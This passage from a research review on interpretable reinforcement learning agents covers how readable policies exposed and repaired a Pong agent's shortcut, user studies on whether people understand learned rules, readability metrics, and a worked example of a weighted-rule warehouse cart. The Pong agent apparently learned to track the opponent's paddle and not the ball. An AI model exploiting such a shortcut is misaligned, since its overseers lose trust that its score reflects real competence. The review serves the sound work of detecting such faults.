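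Object lists protected agents against colour changes, as expected when colour is a separate property or absent from the input. They helped much less when the game itself changed. In Pong, the network given the object list did even worse than the one given pixels, so naming the objects does not prevent the shortcut.

The SCoBots kept their score in Pong. This is the expected result of the repair if the opponent was missing from their input; otherwise, they must have learned to rely on the opponent less than the SCoBots in the original study did. Across the 15 games that people played, the SCoBots' scores held steady or rose in seven, not counting Kangaroo, where they had no points to lose. They had started far behind the pixel-based PPO agent in five of those seven.

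Readability was not necessary for robustness either. One neural agent received its objects as simplified images, with a separate layer for each type of object. Its policy was as hard to read as any other network's, but its score fell only from 19 to 17 when it faced the lazy opponent.

Altered games alone could have exposed the Pong fault, since hiding each moving object in turn would have been a short, systematic search. Delfosse and colleagues used the decision tree to choose which object to hide. Reading the tree should help more as the number of objects and relations grows, because a tester can't try every combination and may not think of the one that matters. But the tree only gave them reason to suspect one decision, and they needed the altered game to find that the whole score depended on it. Emunds and colleagues also combine the two approaches for NEXUS, testing their readable agents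 in modified versions of Kangaroo and Seaquest. They give the neural baselines the same kind of object input, so a difference in robustness can't come from one agent receiving pixels and another receiving objects.

### What the names add to the repair

A developer with an unreadable network could also have repaired the fault after an altered game exposed it. Penalizing the agent for its distance from the ball requires the ball's position during training, but the agent can be any network. Training on games with an invisible opponent should also work, since the repaired SCoBot can play Pong without seeing the opponent.

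With named inputs, a developer can delete the opponent's position and be certain that the agent no longer depends on it, because an agent that never receives the position cannot react to it in any state. A developer who retrains a network on altered games can only test more states, and the old habit may return in one that wasn't tested. However, deleting an input rules out only the dependence on that input, and the new agent may have found a different shortcut among the remaining relations.

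Deleting an input also removes its legitimate uses. A skilled player looks at the opponent's paddle to aim away from it, and the repaired agent can't do this. It didn't need to against Pong's built-in opponent. Against a stronger one, a better repair might keep the opponent in the input and use the penalty to make the agent follow the ball.

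## Experiments on whether people can use readable rules and models

In most cases so far, the people who read an agent's rules had built the agent or knew its game well. The developers of the Pong agent, for instance, knew enough to recognize an odd decision. A limited search, including work from 2025 and 2026, found no study in which other people read a forward-chaining agent's rules and tried to predict its actions or find its faults. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with logic programs, decision trees and rule sets for classification.

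### Learned rules as lessons

The AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988 that the strongest kind of machine learning should teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than they could by studying the data alone. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues tested this with 43 cognitive science students who knew Prolog and logic. The students had to understand a rule from an invented branch of chemistry. The rule had the same structure as the grandparent relation, but the unfamiliar setting disguised this.

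The researchers asked 22 students to find the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. Metagol, the symbolic learner that had solved most of ∂ILP's tasks, also found it. All 22 students then saw Metagol's version, written as four short rules, and answered seven questions about new cases. The 21 who had failed to find the rule scored 5.24 on average, compared with 1.76 on a similar test before they saw it. The other 21 students in the study saw the rules without searching first and scored 4.33. Since this second group had not practised on the earlier test, most of the improvement must have come from the rules.

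People can use a learned rule that they could not have found themselves. However, participants still got between a quarter and almost two fifths of the answers wrong, even though the program was short and had no weights, and they had studied logic. Muggleton and colleagues also found that students who took longer in the family relations experiment tended to score lower (r = −0.38), so hesitation may be a sign that a reader has misunderstood a rule.

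Learned rules can also make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) used a disguised version of noughts and crosses in which players capture territories on islands. Their system learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The rule for winning in two moves is to leave yourself with two pairs and your opponent with none, where a pair is two marks in a line whose third place is empty. Participants saw English text and pictures explaining particular moves, rather than the rules themselves.

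The main trial recruited 90 people online, and the analysis covered the 58 whose scores before training were neither very high nor very low. Half had practised with explanations, and the other half had seen only which moves were correct.

| Positions that a player can win in | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| One move | no clear effect |
| Two moves | better play (p = 0.028) |
| Three moves | worse play (p = 0.005) |

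Ai and colleagues argue that a rule helps only if it is short enough to learn and takes less effort to apply than solving the problem directly. They measure effort by counting the symbols in every step a reader has to work through. Finding one legal move on a partly filled board scores 34 on this scale. The rule for winning in one move saves no effort, because a player can look for the winning move directly. The rule for winning in three moves saves effort but has seven parts when written out in full, and people who learn only some of these parts may play worse than those who rely on their own judgement.

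This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Ai and colleagues used participants' written descriptions of their strategies to estimate how many parts people can learn (two for the online participants and four for students). These descriptions came from the same experiment, so its results are not an independent test of those limits. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, and a trial of the island game with 13 students found no significant effect.

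The harm may also be smaller for someone inspecting an agent. The participants had to remember the explanations and play without them, whereas an inspector can keep the rules on the screen. But an inspector may have trouble describing a policy to someone else. Among online participants who had seen explanations, only 2 of 37 written answers about two-move positions described the strategy fully and clearly. Among students who had seen explanations, 9 of 23 did.

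### Predicting what a policy will do

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the few experiments in which people read a trained policy. Fifteen participants received three policies for CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart: a decision tree, a rule list and a small neural network. For each policy, they worked out which action it would choose in each of five states.

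Participants finished faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as easier to understand and use. Silva and colleagues had simplified the network by making its weights binary, to spare participants the arithmetic. When participants saw the unsimplified network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. Silva and colleagues do not report how many predictions were correct, so the experiment does not show that participants actually understood the tree and the list better.

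Silva and colleagues also converted their policies before people read them. They trained soft decision trees much like Graf and Emami's, then rounded each test to a yes-or-no question about a single input. The table gives the average returns before and after rounding.

| Policy | CartPole | Lunar Lander | Wildfire tracking | StarCraft II mini-game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, before rounding | 500 | 97.9 | −32.0 | 6.6 |
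| Tree, after rounding | 499.5 | −88 | −36.4 | 4.2 |
| Rule list, before rounding | 500 | 84.5 | −32.3 | 11.3 |
| Rule list, after rounding | 414.4 | −78.4 | −39.8 | 0.7 |
| Neural network | 500 | 87.7 | −86.7 | 6.6 |

The experiment used CartPole, where rounding barely reduced the tree's performance. In Lunar Lander, the readable policies performed far worse than the ones that had learned to land. Nobody tested whether people could follow the unrounded trees, which are more like NUDGE's weighted rules because several conditions contribute to a decision at once.

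A newer and larger study provides weaker evidence. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, trained a neural agent to play Ms. Pac-Man, fitted a decision tree to its actions, and asked 50 people to work out the tree's action in four states. The tree's inputs are unnamed numbers from inside a neural network, so a typical step is to check whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. A person can do this correctly without learning anything about ghosts or pellets.

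The questions also don't seem to match the published tree, which tests feature 13 first, while the questions list values only for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands. The published tree is also a shortened version of the one whose scores Qian and colleagues report, so even someone who read it without error would sometimes mispredict the full tree. The results appear only in charts, and participants tried no other kind of model for comparison.

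Being able to predict a model's output doesn't necessarily help people decide when to rely on it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) describes preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. The models gave identical predictions but differed in how many inputs they used and whether they showed their workings. People were better at predicting the output of a visible model with few inputs, but they were no better at following its advice when doing so would have helped them.

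A person supervising an agent could do very well on a test of tracing its rules and naming its next action, yet still overrule it at the wrong times. The experiments involved predictions rather than actions in a game, but there is no obvious reason why agents would be easier to supervise.

### The length and order of rules

Longer rule sets take longer to read, but the kind of complexity also matters. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports experiments in which extra lines and newly defined concepts slowed people down much more than repeated terms did. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) describes the same kind of experiment with rule sets about recipes and medical treatment, which the researchers wrote by hand to control each property separately.

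Invented predicates, such as the four in Jiang and Luo's stacking policy, are new concepts in this sense, so they may slow readers down even when they make a program shorter.

In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), crowd workers compared pairs of rules and said which was more plausible. They did not favour the shorter rules, and on two datasets they clearly preferred the longer ones. Someone inspecting an agent could likewise trust a rule merely because its extra conditions make it sound well considered.

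Whether the rules are ordered matters too. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), students used five kinds of rule model to make predictions. They were least accurate with an ordered list, in which each rule applies only if no earlier rule does. Muggleton and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2016 experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues, in which people who had to describe what a model does were three times as accurate with unordered rules as with an ordered list.

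These results complicate the earlier idea of replacing NUDGE's weights with an ordered list. The list would make the agent's priorities explicit, but people find ordered lists harder to use than unordered rules. However, unordered rules are easier mainly because a reader can scan for the one that applies. In a weighted policy, several rules often apply at once, and the reader has to work out which one takes priority. None of these experiments compared an ordered list with a weighted set of rules, so it is unclear which is easier to use.

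For very small policies, a table may be better than either. Muggleton and colleagues also describe a 2011 experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, in which people were faster, more accurate and more confident with decision tables than with the other formats. The door program that Baugh, Dickens and Russo extracted would fit in a 16-row table.

### Measuring readability without readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues instead measure the size of a policy and the time it takes to compute an action. They evaluated about 40,000 policies this way, far more than people could read, and did not ask anyone to read them. They justify the two measures by showing that they lead to the same general conclusions as earlier user studies, for example that decision trees are easier to follow than neural networks.

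Writing every policy out as plain code was essential. Before this step, policies of the same type got nearly the same measurements even when one had many times more parameters than another. Kohler and colleagues criticize an earlier comparison between neural networks and NUDGE's rules for this reason. That comparison used speed as a measure of interpretability, but one program may have run its calculations in parallel while the other ran them one at a time.

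Kohler and colleagues' measures would need changes before they could be applied to forward chaining. A reader sees a rule about ladders as one line, but the computer evaluates it once for every ladder on the screen. The written-out program would therefore grow with the number of ladders, although the rule would be no harder to understand. Kohler and colleagues mention a related difficulty with loops whose length depends on the state, because the policy's size would then change during an episode.

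They also found that the number of inputs best predicted how readable a good policy could be. A fairly simple tree could play Pong well using the 20 numbers that describe a state, but none of their policies reached the target score in Seaquest, where a state has 180 numbers. Predicates may help by combining many numbers into a few conditions, but the reader then also has to understand the predicate functions, and a measure that counts only the rules leaves them out.

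### Language models as readers and explainers

A language model could replace human readers in these experiments. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) proposes a score called LINT. One language model describes a program in English, and another tries to rebuild the program from the description. The closer the rebuilt program is to the original, the higher the score. Deliberately obfuscated programs scored lower, as expected if the score measures readability. However, the evaluation did not include human readers, who may not understand a program that is clear to a language model.

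LINT would also fail to detect a predicate with the wrong meaning. If a policy contains the rule "wait if a person is close", both models can describe and copy that rule perfectly, even if the function that computes "close" is broken.

Language models can also write explanations for people. Qian and colleagues had one explain a decision by their Ms. Pac-Man tree, and it wrote that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and two other features were below theirs. This explanation is accurate, but it only repeats the tree in sentences.

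Explanations that read well may not help people learn. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), named after Michie's term, compared people who learned a strategy by themselves with people who received explanations. Short explanations by experts helped the learners who started out stronger. Explanations from an automated pipeline built on a language model did not, although they got higher quality ratings. Developers who ask users only whether an explanation is good could therefore choose the less useful one.

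A better test is to ask people what the agent will do next. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) includes such a question in a study of two simulated rescue agents, but the question is about the next move "according to the explanation". A correct answer shows that the explanation is clear. To find out whether the explanation is true, researchers also have to compare the answer with the agent's actual move.

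### Six rules for a warehouse cart

An invented example makes it easier to see what these findings mean for a weighted policy. Suppose a cart moves left and right along a warehouse aisle, collects parcels and takes them to an exit. It has six rules:

```
0.85  wait  :- close(person).
0.70  left  :- low(battery), on_left(charger).
0.70  right :- low(battery), on_right(charger).
0.60  left  :- empty(cart), on_left(parcel).
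0.60  right :- empty(cart), on_right(parcel).
0.50  right :- on_right(exit).
```

The value of a rule is its weight multiplied by the truth values of its conditions. If two rules support the same action, the action gets the larger value, which is nearly the result of soft-or with a small γ. The cart takes the action with the highest value.

A reader can probably predict the cart's action when only one rule applies. For example, if nobody is near, the battery is full, the cart is empty, and both the parcel and the exit are on the left, the cart goes left. The students in the chemistry experiment did a similar task, which was harder because they had to connect several facts.

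A reader might also notice that the last rule doesn't check whether the cart is carrying a parcel, so an empty cart may drive to the exit, and that there is no rule for an exit on the left. Finding these faults takes only the rules and some knowledge of the cart's job. However, the evidence that people would find them is indirect, because the experiments above asked people to apply or describe rules, not to look for faults.

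Predicting what the cart will do is much harder when several conditions are partly true. For example, a person might be at a medium distance and the battery might be getting low, with the charger on the left and the parcel and exit on the right.

| Rule | Weight | Truth of conditions | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the person | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Left to the charger | 0.70 | 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.50 |
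| Right to the parcel | 0.60 | 1.0 × 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Right to the exit | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The cart goes right to fetch the parcel. The parcel rule has the highest value, followed by charging and then safety, which is the opposite of what someone would expect from reading the weights as a list of priorities. The cart stops for the person only when the truth value of close(person) is above 0.57 / 0.85 = 0.67, and a reader can't tell from the rules what distance that is.

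Working this out for all six rules takes ten multiplications and five comparisons. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) describes a measure that counts such mental operations and cites a finding that people can easily interpret a model that uses up to seven pieces of information. The cart's policy has ten conditions and six weights. None of the experiments asked people to combine weights like these. The closest comparison is Silva and colleagues' simplified network, which took people longer than the tree or the list even though its weights were binary.

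As with NUDGE, the reader also needs to know how the agent turns values into actions. With a plain softmax, the cart would wait with probability 0.31, go left with probability 0.33 and go right with probability 0.36.

To test how much the weights matter to readers, researchers could give one group these six rules and another group an ordered list with similar priorities. Each group would then predict what its own cart does in the same states.

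A wrong predicate is the hardest fault to notice. If a programmer made the mistake that appears in BlendRL's printed code, close(person) would be nearly 1 when the person is far away and would fall as they approach. The cart would stop for people at the other end of the aisle but keep moving when someone was near its wheels. The first rule would still look sensible, and nothing else in the list would reveal the mistake.

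The experiments provide no evidence that people would catch this fault, because the researchers gave participants the facts and no reason to doubt them. To find it, an inspector would have to place a person at a few known distances and check the value of close(person) at each.
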